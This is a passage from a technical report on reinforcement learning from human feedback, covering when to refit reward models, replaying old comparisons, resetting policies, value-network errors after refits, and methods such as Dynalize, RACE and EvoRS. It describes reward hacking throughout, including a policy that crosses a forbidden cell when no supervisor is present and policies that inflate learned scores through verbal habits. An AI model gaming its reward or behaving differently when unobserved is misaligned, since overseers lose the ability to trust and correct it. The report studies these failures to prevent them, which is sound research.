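The other two tasks went less well. In one, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the flawed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The reward model had trained only on scenes with a supervisor. When the supervisor was sometimes absent, the policy exploited the model's errors, and in nine of ten runs its true performance fell below that of the worst oracle run. In the second, where a bucket makes all plants look watered, true performance also fell while the observed reward rose.

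Freezing the reward model was also risky in a task where it usually succeeded. In one run with an ant-like robot, the policy drove the frozen model's predicted reward far above any achievable level, while its true performance collapsed. This failure isn't visible in the average over ten runs, but a developer who can train only once could end up with the failed policy.

These tasks differ from RLHF because the new feedback was corrupt, so the old reward model was more reliable than the data that would have updated it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the labeller stayed reliable while the policy began to behave in new ways. Both results fit the rule that a refit helps when the new labels are more accurate than the existing reward model on the policy's current behaviour.

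If a policy learns to write wrong answers that annotators find convincing, fresh human comparisons will teach the reward model to favour those answers. A developer can look for this by having experts check a sample of the new labels before each refit.

Opryshko and colleagues suggest filtering observations instead of freezing. Their algorithm simulates further training with and without a suspicious new observation, scores both resulting policies with the current reward and value estimates, and rejects the observation if including it lowers the score. This kept performance close to the oracle's in all seven tasks, but training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method also requires a reward model that already scores the exploit as worse.

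### Measuring when a refit is due

The right interval depends on how quickly the policy changes and how well the reward model generalises to the policy's new answers. A developer can measure both, but none of these studies provides an interval to copy. The method below suits periodic RLHF, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Start with a freshly fitted reward model and freeze it. Train the policy on its scores, and pause at several checkpoints to collect new pairs of answers from the current policy. Have annotators compare them, and record how often the reward model ranks the annotators' choice higher. At each checkpoint, also measure the KL divergence from the policy at the last refit. Suppose that 1,000 pairs per checkpoint give these results:

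| Policy updates since refit | KL divergence since refit (nats) | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 200 | 1 | 70% |
| 300 | 2.25 | 68% |
| 400 | 4 | 64% |
| 500 | 6.25 | 58% |

The developer then chooses the lowest acceptable accuracy. A random guess is right half the time, so a reward model with 72% accuracy is 22 points better than chance. If the developer is willing to lose about a quarter of that advantage, the minimum is 66%, and the last checkpoint above it is at 300 updates.

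With 1,000 pairs, however, the margin of error at that checkpoint is about 3 points, so the true accuracy could be 65%. The developer can either refit after 200 updates, to be safe, or collect more comparisons. With 3,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points, and another result of 68% would justify the longer interval.

The developer should record the limit as 2.25 nats, not as 300 updates, so that it remains useful if the policy's learning rate changes.

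### Checking that each refit has enough labels

An interval that keeps the reward model accurate is useful only if each refit has enough labels to restore its accuracy. To find out, train several copies of the reward model on different numbers of new labels and test them all on the same 1,000 held-out pairs from the current policy. In the example, the results after 300 updates are:

| New labels | Accuracy on current pairs |
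|---|---|
| 0 (old reward model) | 68% |
| 500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 71% |
| 4,000 | 71% |

One-point differences here are probably noise. If two copies disagree on 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 1.2 points, so only the improvement from 68% to 71% stands out. The refit needs about 2,000 labels, and doubling that number has no visible benefit.

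The test also helps separate two reasons for falling accuracy. The old reward model's accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and a refit with ample data brings it back only to 71%. About three of the four lost points therefore come from an outdated reward model. The remaining point may be lost because the policy's answers have become more alike and thus harder to rank, which no refit can correct. If accuracy falls and refits barely improve it, a developer should check how often annotators agree with one another before shortening the interval between refits.

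Now suppose the developer plans 6,000 policy updates and can afford 60,000 labels. The choice of interval determines how many labels each refit gets:

| Refit interval | Refits | Labels per refit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 updates | 60 | 1,000 | Too few labels to improve the reward model reliably |
| 300 updates | 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 for training and 1,000 for testing |
| 500 updates | 12 | 5,000 | Enough labels, but accuracy falls to 58% before each refit |

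Only the middle row meets both conditions. It balances lag against noise, as in the earlier one-variable model. With half the budget, refitting every 300 updates would provide 1,500 labels per refit, too few for training once the developer sets some aside for testing. Lengthening the interval would push the accuracy below the limit. The developer could instead stop the policy after 3,000 updates, choose more informative comparisons, or reuse labels from earlier rounds, which the next section discusses.

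A reward model can be accurate on average but still misjudge the answers it scores highest, which are the ones training pushes the policy towards. Some test pairs should therefore compare the highest-scoring of several answers with one chosen at random. If the reward model is right on 68% of ordinary pairs but only 60% of these, developers should refit it earlier than they would based on average accuracy alone.

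Measuring accuracy also doesn't reveal whether successive refits push the policy back and forth, as they did in example B even though every refit was perfect. The measured interval is therefore an upper limit, and growing swings in answer length or another behavior are a reason to shorten it.

The accuracy curve can change as training continues, so the developer should update it at every refit. This needs no extra labels, because the developer can test the old reward model on all the new comparisons before training on them. If accuracy at a given divergence has fallen from 68% to 63%, the next interval should be shorter. This report later covers schedules that make this adjustment automatically, based on the state of training.

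## What to keep and what to reset at each refit

Two runs with the same refit interval can behave very differently because, at each refit, the developer also chooses which comparisons the reward model trains on, whether to keep using earlier reward models, and where the policy starts its next round. These choices affect how far the reward model and the policy each move per round, which determined whether they settled in example B.

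Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of these choices, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the labeller. Their policy was Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a second set of runs. In each of the four rounds, the gold reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model from the same initial parameters and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

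Most results are averages over eight random seeds. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The number of steps was almost the only limit on overoptimisation, and beyond about 200 nats the first round's gold score fell below zero.

### Which comparisons to train on

Wolf and colleagues compared three datasets, restarting the policy from its original parameters in every round:

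| Training data | Comparisons in round four | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds together | 4,000 | Highest gold score, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 (250 from each) | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than a single round |

All three kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. The second and third rows use the same number of comparisons, so the small difference between them reflects the mix of old and new answers. That difference is weak evidence because the latest-only version had just four seeds. The first row has the same mix as the second but four times as many comparisons, and its larger advantage suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the age of the data.

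Keeping the comparisons from every round requires more training. Over four rounds, the reward models process a total of 10,000 comparisons per epoch instead of 4,000. The developer has already paid for the labels, so reusing them adds no labeling cost.

Old comparisons can also dampen oscillations. In example B with a gain of 3, suppose the policy converges fully in every round and the reward model fits the average of its data. The policy's deviation then develops as follows:

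| Round | Latest comparisons only | All comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | −27 | −1 |
| 5 | 81 | 0 |

In round $n$, the newest data make up only $1/n$ of the total, so the reward model's steps shrink, much like the step sizes in Borkar's theorem. In this model the swings eventually die out at any positive gain, but at a gain of 10 they first grow to 252 times their initial size.

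The same averaging causes lag in a long run. By round 20, the newest comparisons are only 5% of the data, so those that expose a flaw the policy has just started to exploit may have little influence on the fit. A neural network can partly avoid this by learning different scores for different kinds of answers, though a small network has less capacity to do so.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi^1$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi^i$ is the current one, each comparison gets the weight

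$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the weighted fit, a pair counts four times if both its answers have become twice as likely under the current policy. With enough data, this fit approaches the best reward model for the current policy's answers. If the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, an unweighted fit generally doesn't, however many labels it has.

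The weights can become extreme for long answers. If the current policy gives every token a 5% higher probability, a pair of 100-token answers gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such pairs dominate the fit. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this problem but introduces some bias. A power of 0.1, for example, turns 17,000 into about 2.7. Ackermann and colleagues report better final policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks, without any new labels. But reweighting cannot provide information about kinds of answer that are missing from the old data.

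### Replay as a compromise

Replay mixes a limited share of old data into each new training set. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an early example for a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. At each refit, the existing reward model continues training on the current policy's answers, and replay adds 10% of historical data. The policy also continues from its latest state, and the reference policy for the KL penalty is reset to that state.

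Two rounds of this procedure improved results considerably, with most of the gain in the first. The experiment doesn't show whether 10% is a good share, because the gain comes from the whole procedure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead for a later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because its developers found that a neural reward model may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

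As of 2026, there is no standard practice. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates online RLHF as a refit on the whole dataset after every new comparison. *CAFE* (2026), a method for training search agents, instead rebuilds its feedback data from fresh attempts in each round. Its agent and critic are the same model, which keeps its parameters between rounds, so it can retain what it learned from earlier data without keeping the data.

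*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) takes a middle course and aims to fill 20% of each batch with replayed cases, drawn only from those the system previously got wrong. Once enough failures have accumulated, a batch of 64 contains 13 old cases and 51 new ones. The algorithm also swaps the order of the two answers in each replayed pair, along with the label, which should make it harder to learn a preference for whichever answer comes first. Replaying only failures makes good use of a small number of replayed cases, but it can also keep bringing back mislabelled pairs, because a good model's output will keep failing to match their labels.

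### Combining old and new reward models

A developer can keep the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' parameters into a single model. At 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters clearly improved on using the latest reward model alone, and none of the three methods matched training on all the data.

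A plausible reason is that averaging can weaken a later model's correction. Suppose the first reward model overrates compliments by 2 points, and the second, trained on answers full of compliments, penalises them by 1. The average still rewards compliments by half a point. Taking the lowest score preserves the correction, but one model's mistakenly low score is then enough to give a good answer a low score overall. The models' scores must also be comparable, because if one model's scores are all 5 points below the others', the minimum will nearly always come from that model.

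With 160 million parameters, averaging the reward models' scores and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better, and came close to the all-data result by round four. Both methods run every reward model throughout policy training, so they need more compute with each round. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this. For a developer who still has the old comparisons, training one reward model on all the comparisons is simpler and better supported by evidence.

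### Where to restart the policy

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy: the original fine-tuned model, the final policy from the previous round, and an interpolation between the previous round's first and last parameters,

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

If every round moves the parameters the same distance in the same direction, round four starts 1.5 rounds' worth of movement from the original model with $\eta = 0.5$, compared with three rounds' worth without interpolation.

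Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that trained on the same kind of sampled data but restarted each time improved in every round, so the difference came from the starting point. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

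Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that a policy's answers become too alike after long optimisation. A policy can learn only from differences between the answers it produces. If a bad habit appears in 99.9% of answers, about three quarters of all batches of 256 answers will contain none without the habit, so the policy has nothing better to reinforce. New labels will also provide little information about the habit, because only about two in 1,000 comparisons will pair an answer that has it with one that doesn't. Even a perfectly corrected reward model would therefore change such a policy slowly.

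The KL penalty can make recovery even harder. For interpolated policies, it measured divergence from the policy at the start of the current round. If that starting policy is already overoptimised, the penalty pulls the new policy back towards it. The effect was negligible here because the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, but it would matter with a stronger penalty. *DeepSeekMath*'s procedure moves the reference in the same way.

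Continuing to train the same policy after a refit can work. In the online schedule of Asghari and colleagues, the policy and the reward model both kept their parameters, although the policy needed the affirmative nudge to avoid collapse. A policy that changes only a little before each correction has less time to lose its variety than one that takes 6,000 steps. Lang and colleagues restarted their policy from the fine-tuned model after their single refit, but they did not test continuing with the existing policy.

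### What a reset costs

All three starting points in Wolf and colleagues' experiment used the same amount of computing, about 35 hours per seed on one graphics processor, plus 18 hours for scoring with the gold reward model. A reset discards the policy's earlier progress. The policy takes 24,000 steps over four rounds, but the final version keeps the result of only the last 6,000.

A version of example B shows how this limits the policy. Suppose that every round starts again from a base policy with deviation $p_0$, and that training covers a share $1-q$ of the distance to the best response. With a gain of 3,

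$$p_{k+1} = q\,p_0 - 3(1-q)\,p_k$$

If the policy covers a quarter of the distance, this value settles at $0.43\,p_0$. More rounds don't lower it further, because the policy restarts from the base policy each round and can move only a limited distance from it. If the policy continued from its previous state instead, the value would reach zero.

Resets also reduce the safe interval in this example, from 68 policy updates to 40. A policy that continues without a reset keeps part of its previous position, which dampens the swings, and a reset removes that damping. Resets protect against a stuck policy, but they don't stop oscillation. Combining resets with data from all rounds, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, adds damping to the reward model.

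Retraining everything on a growing dataset, as in Asghari and colleagues' periodic schedule, takes more compute in larger runs. If each round adds one block of labels, eight rounds process $1+2+\dots+8 = 36$ blocks, whereas a single pass would process eight. Halving the interval between rounds nearly doubles the total, to 68 blocks of the original size.

### Why the gains flattened

Most methods gained little after the third round. Wolf and colleagues observe that the reward model's scores and the gold scores had moved closer together by then, which left less error to correct. The experiment's design probably contributed too, because new data doubled the training set in round two but enlarged it by only a third in round four, and every restarted policy had the same 6,000 steps to improve.

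Some overoptimisation remained under every method. Average scores can hide it, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of gold and learned scores. The mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round. This comparison can also miss disagreements, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while ranking the answers differently. Training on the latest data alone gave a consistently low mismatch in round four, but the resulting policies had lower gold scores than those from training on all the data.

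More rounds might not lead to a fixed point. Restarting the policy removes its dependence on earlier reward models, but Perdomo and colleagues' theorem also requires that the answers not be too sensitive to the current reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates this requirement, so convergence isn't guaranteed.

### How far the results apply to larger models

The advantage of keeping all comparisons is the finding most likely to carry over, because more labels generally make a reward model more accurate. But the advantage may be smaller elsewhere, because a thousand comparisons per round is very few, and a developer with 25,000 new labels per round has less to gain from the old ones. The gold reward model's preferences also never changed, whereas human annotators may receive new guidelines between rounds, which can make old labels contradict new ones.

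The results on combining reward models are less certain. They changed when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. Interpolated policies also did much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect these policies could match or overtake restarted ones after more rounds.

The weak KL penalty matters more than policy size when deciding whether to reset. Gao and colleagues found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But stopping a run well before its gold score collapses leaves a policy that can still recover, so a reset is less necessary. A developer can test this cheaply by training a restarted policy and a continued one on the same reward model for one round, then having annotators compare their answers.

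### The value network after a refit

A refit also leaves other parts of the training system out of date, such as PPO's value network, which still predicts the old reward model's scores. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect which policy the objective favors, but if the refit shifts it, the value network's predictions can be badly wrong.

PPO judges each token by its advantage, which measures how much better the result was than the value network expected:

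$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The setting $\lambda$, often 0.95, reduces the influence of later surprises. Suppose that the old reward model gave the policy's answers an average score of 1 and the refitted one gives them 3, with the same ranking and the same gaps. The value network still expects 1. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so the extra 2 points enter there, and a token $k$ steps earlier receives $2\lambda^k$ of undeserved advantage:

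| Tokens still to come | Error with $\lambda = 0.95$ | Error with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the answer ends here) | 2.00 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, ending the answer now looks 1.85 points better than writing 50 more tokens, although the reward model doesn't score shorter answers higher. The first updates after the refit therefore shorten the answers. Subtracting the batch's average advantage, as many PPO implementations do, doesn't remove this difference.

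A downward shift has the opposite effect and lengthens the answers. This case is more worrying because a refit that corrects overoptimisation will usually lower the scores of the policy's current answers. If the policy had been exploiting a preference for length, its first updates on the corrected reward model could make the answers even longer.

With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the same error, which cancels out on average but adds noise. Two answers with true advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 are estimated at 2.5 and 1.5, so the update makes both more likely. The mean squared advantage rises 17-fold, from 0.25 to 4.25.

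The value network may be slow to correct its errors. In mathematics experiments from *VinePPO* (2024), the accuracy of PPO's value network started low and rose gradually to 65%. For most of training, the network ranked possible next steps little better than chance.

### Re-centring and warming up

The simplest remedy is to re-centre the scores. Before policy training resumes, the developer scores a sample of the policy's current answers with both the old and new reward models, then subtracts the difference between the averages, here 2, from every score from the new model. The value network's prediction of 1 is then correct again, and all the errors in the table disappear.

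Re-centring removes only a shift that is the same for every prompt. If scores rose by 3 on mathematics prompts and by 1 on poems, subtracting 2 leaves errors of 1 and −1. Re-centring also leaves any change of scale, and doubling the gaps between scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, widening the gap between two answers from 1 to 2 would increase the better answer's advantage in relative probability from a factor of about 7 to about 55. Dividing the new scores by the ratio of the new model's standard deviation to the old model's, measured on the same answers, restores the old scale. Any running average that the training code uses to normalise rewards needs resetting too.

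Warming up the value network handles differences between prompts. The developer freezes the policy, lets it write answers, and trains only the value network on the new scores, which takes computing time but no labels. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error, 30 steps reduce an error of 2 to less than 0.1.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues tested such a warm-up of the value network at the start of training, on long mathematical solutions. Developers often initialise the value network from the reward model, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this for short summaries because it can greatly improve the first policy updates. On long solutions, this initialisation hurt training. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so early tokens appeared too good,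 and the policy's answers became much shorter.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the value network on a fixed policy's answers first, and used $\lambda = 1$ for the value network and 0.95 for the policy. The two changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0, and *VAPO* (2025) adopts both. These experiments used rule-based rewards and no refits, but $\lambda$ matters for a refit too. With $\lambda = 0.95$, only 0.6% of a change in the final score reaches the value network's target 100 tokens before the end, so a warm-up would correct the value estimates near the end of each answer long before those at the beginning.

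Some algorithms avoid the mismatch by having no value network. *DeepSeekMath* introduced one of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 5, 7 and 9. A refit can therefore shift or stretch the scores without affecting the first updates. But scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 also produce the same three values, so a difference that may be pure noise counts as much as a real one.

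Stored reward scores also go out of date when the reward model is refit. Methods for robots often keep past experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how PEBBLE, a method from 2021, rescores this experience whenever its reward model changes, and *CoRe* (2026) does the same after every reward update. Without rescoring, the policy would keep learning from the old reward model's mistakes after a refit corrects them.

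## Recognising instability and timing refits by the state of training

Training logs usually record the reward model's score, the KL divergence and the length of the answers. A healthy run and a failing one can look alike on all three, so catching a failure early requires logging a few more quantities. When one of these becomes abnormal, the next step is to check whether the relative speed of the two learners is the cause, because refitting the reward model sooner helps only if it is.

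### The reward rises while outside benchmarks fall

Baldo and colleagues recorded this pattern in both clinical counselling and creative writing. They trained a language model against a frozen reward model for 200 steps and regularly tested it on an outside benchmark. For counselling they used MindEval, which rates simulated conversations with patients from 1 to 6, and for writing they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100. Both benchmark scores rose and then fell, while the reward kept climbing.

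Simple word counts also showed the problem. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits appeared even in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned the online forum that was the source of the writing prompts rose from 1% to 59%. Tracking common openings and fast-spreading words takes almost no effort.

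The accuracy tests described earlier show whether relative speed is the likely cause of instability. If a refit on fresh labels does not restore the reward model's accuracy on current answers, refitting sooner would not help. If the reward and the benchmark fall together, the developer should check the policy's update rule first, since that probably caused the "tanking" that Asghari and colleagues observed.

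### Penalties on top of a frozen reward model

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above average for their prompt.
2. It may add one written penalty, provided that the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts.
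3. A smaller language model checks every new answer against all active penalties, and each one that applies takes 0.5 points off the reward.
4. A penalty lapses once no sampled answer triggers it.

An answer with a reward-model score of 2 and three bad habits therefore receives a reward of 0.5 during policy training. The table lists the benchmark scores.

| Task | Reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
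|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling (1–6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Writing (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Writing (0–100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties nearly stopped the decline and also raised the peak, so stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would not have done as well. The penalised policies ended with lower reward-model scores, 0.92 against 1.00 in counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 in writing, so a developer choosing by reward would have picked the worse policy in both domains.

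In effect, Dynalize adds a fast correction to a fixed reward model. But frequent reviews of the answers do not guarantee quick corrections. Dynalize added the penalty for casual openings such as "Okay, so" only at step 47, although the first penalty had been in force since step 5. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the five-step interval, so their results don't show whether it is a good one.

The authors' company, Sword Health, supplied the private counselling conversations and the counselling reward model, so outsiders cannot repeat that experiment. Several authors also helped create MindEval. The writing experiment, which used a published reward model and prompts, showed the same pattern. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged both benchmarks, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result.

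### Why a refit can fail whatever its timing

Baldo and colleagues refitted a counselling reward model using the list of exploits and examples that Dynalize produces, but the new policy failed like the first one. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the roughly 30,000 on which the original reward model had trained. In each new pair, the rejected answer showed at least one listed exploit and the preferred answer showed none. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

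The method of choosing preferred answers probably explains part of this. Nobody compared the new pairs by hand. Instead, a preferred answer had to score above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. This was meant to ensure quality, but it also passed any error missing from the list on to the new reward model. Suppose an unlisted bad habit appears in 20% of answers and adds one standard deviation to their scores. It will appear in about 43% of the answers above the 75th percentile, so the refit teaches the new reward model to favour it.

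Even perfect labels for the listed habits would leave the others uncorrected. Suppose a reward model overrates a listed habit by 2 points and an unlisted one by 1.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy's best response makes an answer with the first habit about 55 times as likely as an equally good answer without it. If a refit removes that error completely, the second habit still makes an answer about 37 times as likely. The policy can still get almost as much excess reward from the second habit as it did from the first, and a faster refit would only make it switch sooner.

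A refit can also overcorrect. Most of the original penalties concerned padding, such as long restatements and unrequested explanations. Exploits of the retrained reward model included replies as curt as "Night." and other closing lines with little content. The new reward model may have learned that shorter is better from seeing so many padded answers rejected.

The usual accuracy test did not predict any of this. The old reward model ranked 78.48% of the test pairs correctly, and the new one ranked 78.61% correctly.

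This is strong evidence against relying on a refit just because it targets known exploits, but weaker evidence against refitting in general. The reward model was refitted only once and then frozen again, and Baldo and colleagues did not compare Dynalize with repeated refits on fresh human labels. Before shortening the interval between refits, a developer should have experts check how the refitted reward model ranks its highest-scoring answers.

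### Exploits that return after a refit

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits of the retrained reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones, but both lists include asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question, and offering a menu of answers. Some of the habits that the refit was supposed to remove therefore persisted after it.

An exploit can also return because a developer removes a correction too early. In the writing experiment, Dynalize introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to reintroduce it at step 45. A single step without the exploit is poor evidence that the policy has stopped using it. If the exploit persists in 0.2% of answers, a batch of 512 will contain no example about 36% of the time.

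To diagnose a returning exploit, the developer can measure each known habit with the same test at the end of every refit interval. Suppose average answer length deviates from its long-run level by +10, −15 and then +22 words. The deviations alternate in sign and grow, as in the oscillation in example B, so the likely cause is the relative speed of the reward model and policy. Shorter intervals or smaller reward-model steps should reduce the swings.

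If the habit disappears after each refit and then returns in the same direction, speed is a less likely cause. The developer should check whether the latest training data still contain comparisons that penalise the habit, since a reward model trained only on recent answers can stop penalising something that earlier data had corrected. If the habit never declines even though the new reward model clearly scores it lower, the policy's answers may no longer be varied enough for it to recover without a reset.

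### Scores that no longer distinguish outputs

Under GRPO, a prompt has no effect on the policy if all its answers get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. The average reward may look excellent at that point.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all answers in a group receive identical rewards when the evaluator learns too. One language model with 8 billion parameters alternately acted as the policy and wrote the rubrics for judging answers, while a small frozen model applied the rubrics. Training alternated between 50 policy steps and 50 rubric steps, a fixed schedule taken from an earlier method, EvoLM. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with identical rewards was 27–32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Each figure has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so the late rise is probably real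 but its size is uncertain. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

Looking at the rubrics would not have revealed the problem. The share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% to 99% over the first 600 steps, while the share of tied groups fell only from 32% to 27%.

Ties have several possible causes, and only one of them is a matter of speed:

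- **The answers are nearly identical.** Then the policy has lost variety, and no refit can separate them. Comparing their wording will show this.
- **The answers differ, and people prefer some to others.** Then the evaluator has fallen behind, and updating it sooner should help.
- **The answers differ but are equally good.** Then the tie is correct, and the developer can drop the prompt.

The scoring format can also create ties. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, scored the same answers with both a checklist and graded scores. Between the start of one training run and step 120, the share of groups that the checklist could not separate rose from 19% to 53%, while the share that graded scores could not separate fell from 50% to 34%. Rescoring a sample in another format is therefore an easy test to run before changing the refit schedule.

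### Switching when the scores saturate

Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, lets the state of training decide when to switch between policy and rubric training. In the policy phase, it counts a group of answers as saturated if their average score is high and its standard deviation is at most 0.06. If $f_t$ is the share of saturated groups at step $t$, RACE follows the smoothed share

$$\hat f_t = \alpha f_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat f_{t-1}$$

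and starts a rubric phase when $\hat f_t$ reaches a threshold, initially 0.40. The smoothed share restarts from zero in each policy phase. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1, a single fully saturated batch raises it by at most 0.1, whereas batches that are all 60% saturated trigger the switch after 11 steps.

RACE ends the rubric phase when improvement levels off. It compares the average rubric reward over the latest five steps with the average over the previous five, and returns to training the policy when the gain is 0.005 or less.

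RACE also excludes a group from policy training when its answers have nearly identical scores. If those answers differ in wording or meaning, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for the next rubric phase, where it rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between their scores.

The table compares schedules after 500 policy updates. The first score column shows the policy's average over eight benchmarks, and the second shows how well the rubrics pick the better answer on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

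| Schedule | Policy | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| RACE without adjusting its thresholds | 72.1 | 47.1 |
| RACE with random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| RACE with fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| EvoLM, fixed phases of 50 steps | 71.3 | 46.0 |

RACE beat EvoLM on all eight benchmarks with 200 rubric updates instead of 500, which suggests that updating the evaluator at the right time can help more than updating it often. The average policy phase shortened from 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, so a fixed interval chosen early in the run would have become too long.

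The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the triggers from the effect of the phase lengths they produce. RACE adjusts its thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and rubric phases near 12, but Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed schedule of 25 and 12. When they lowered the targets to 10 and 5, the policy average fell to 71.4, about the same as with fixed phases, so a developer who adopts the triggers still has to choose sensible targets. Chen and colleagues also ran RACE three times but took the baselines' results from earlier reports, so small differences should be treated with caution.

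Sorting the groups affected the policy at least as much as timing did. When policy training used every group, the average fell to 70.8, probably because GRPO rescales scores in a way that gives small random differences full weight.

With RACE, 24.5% of groups over the whole run still had identical rewards, and in 95.5% of these ties, every answer scored at least 0.8. The typical spread within a group also shrank, from 0.073 to 0.064. Unlike under the fixed schedule, the share of ties did not rise late in the run, though the two measurements used different prompts.

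A more serious limitation is that RACE can reinforce the old rubric's mistakes. The old rubric determines which answer in a saved pair counts as better, and the new rubric is rewarded for separating them further in the same direction, even if that order is wrong. RACE therefore restores differences between scores without checking that they are correct, so a developer who uses it with human preferences would want people to label at least some of the saved pairs.

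Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a static test can be a poor way to judge an evaluator. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above RACE's rubrics, but the policy trained with it was the weakest in the comparison, averaging 63.5.

### Reviewing often and changing only with evidence

EvoRS reviews the reward on a fixed schedule but has no fixed schedule for changing it. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play for 120 steps. Every five steps, a language-model agent examined recent answers and their scores, diagnosed a weakness in the reward and proposed several repairs. A repair could alter the criteria, the scoring format or how several scores combine.

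EvoRS then applies the current reward and each candidate replacement to the same recent answers, usually from 12 prompts. Some of these prompts are chosen for their low, high or widely varying scores, and the rest are chosen at random. A candidate qualifies only if it runs without errors, still separates the answers, and makes none of the reliability measures clearly worse. EvoRS adopts the best qualifying candidate if it improves on the current reward, and otherwise keeps the current reward.

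| Version | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS's final reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS without comparing candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| EvoRS without rejecting updates | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| EvoRS without memory of earlier reviews | 56.9 | 62.4 |

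The scores are averages over three language-model judges. The differences in writing are small, but those in role-play are large enough to be informative. When Li and colleagues froze the reward that EvoRS had reached by the end of training and used it from the beginning, the policy ended slightly below its starting score. Either a reward that suits a late policy does not suit an early one, or any frozen reward becomes exploitable within 120 steps. Either explanation is a reason to update the reward during training.

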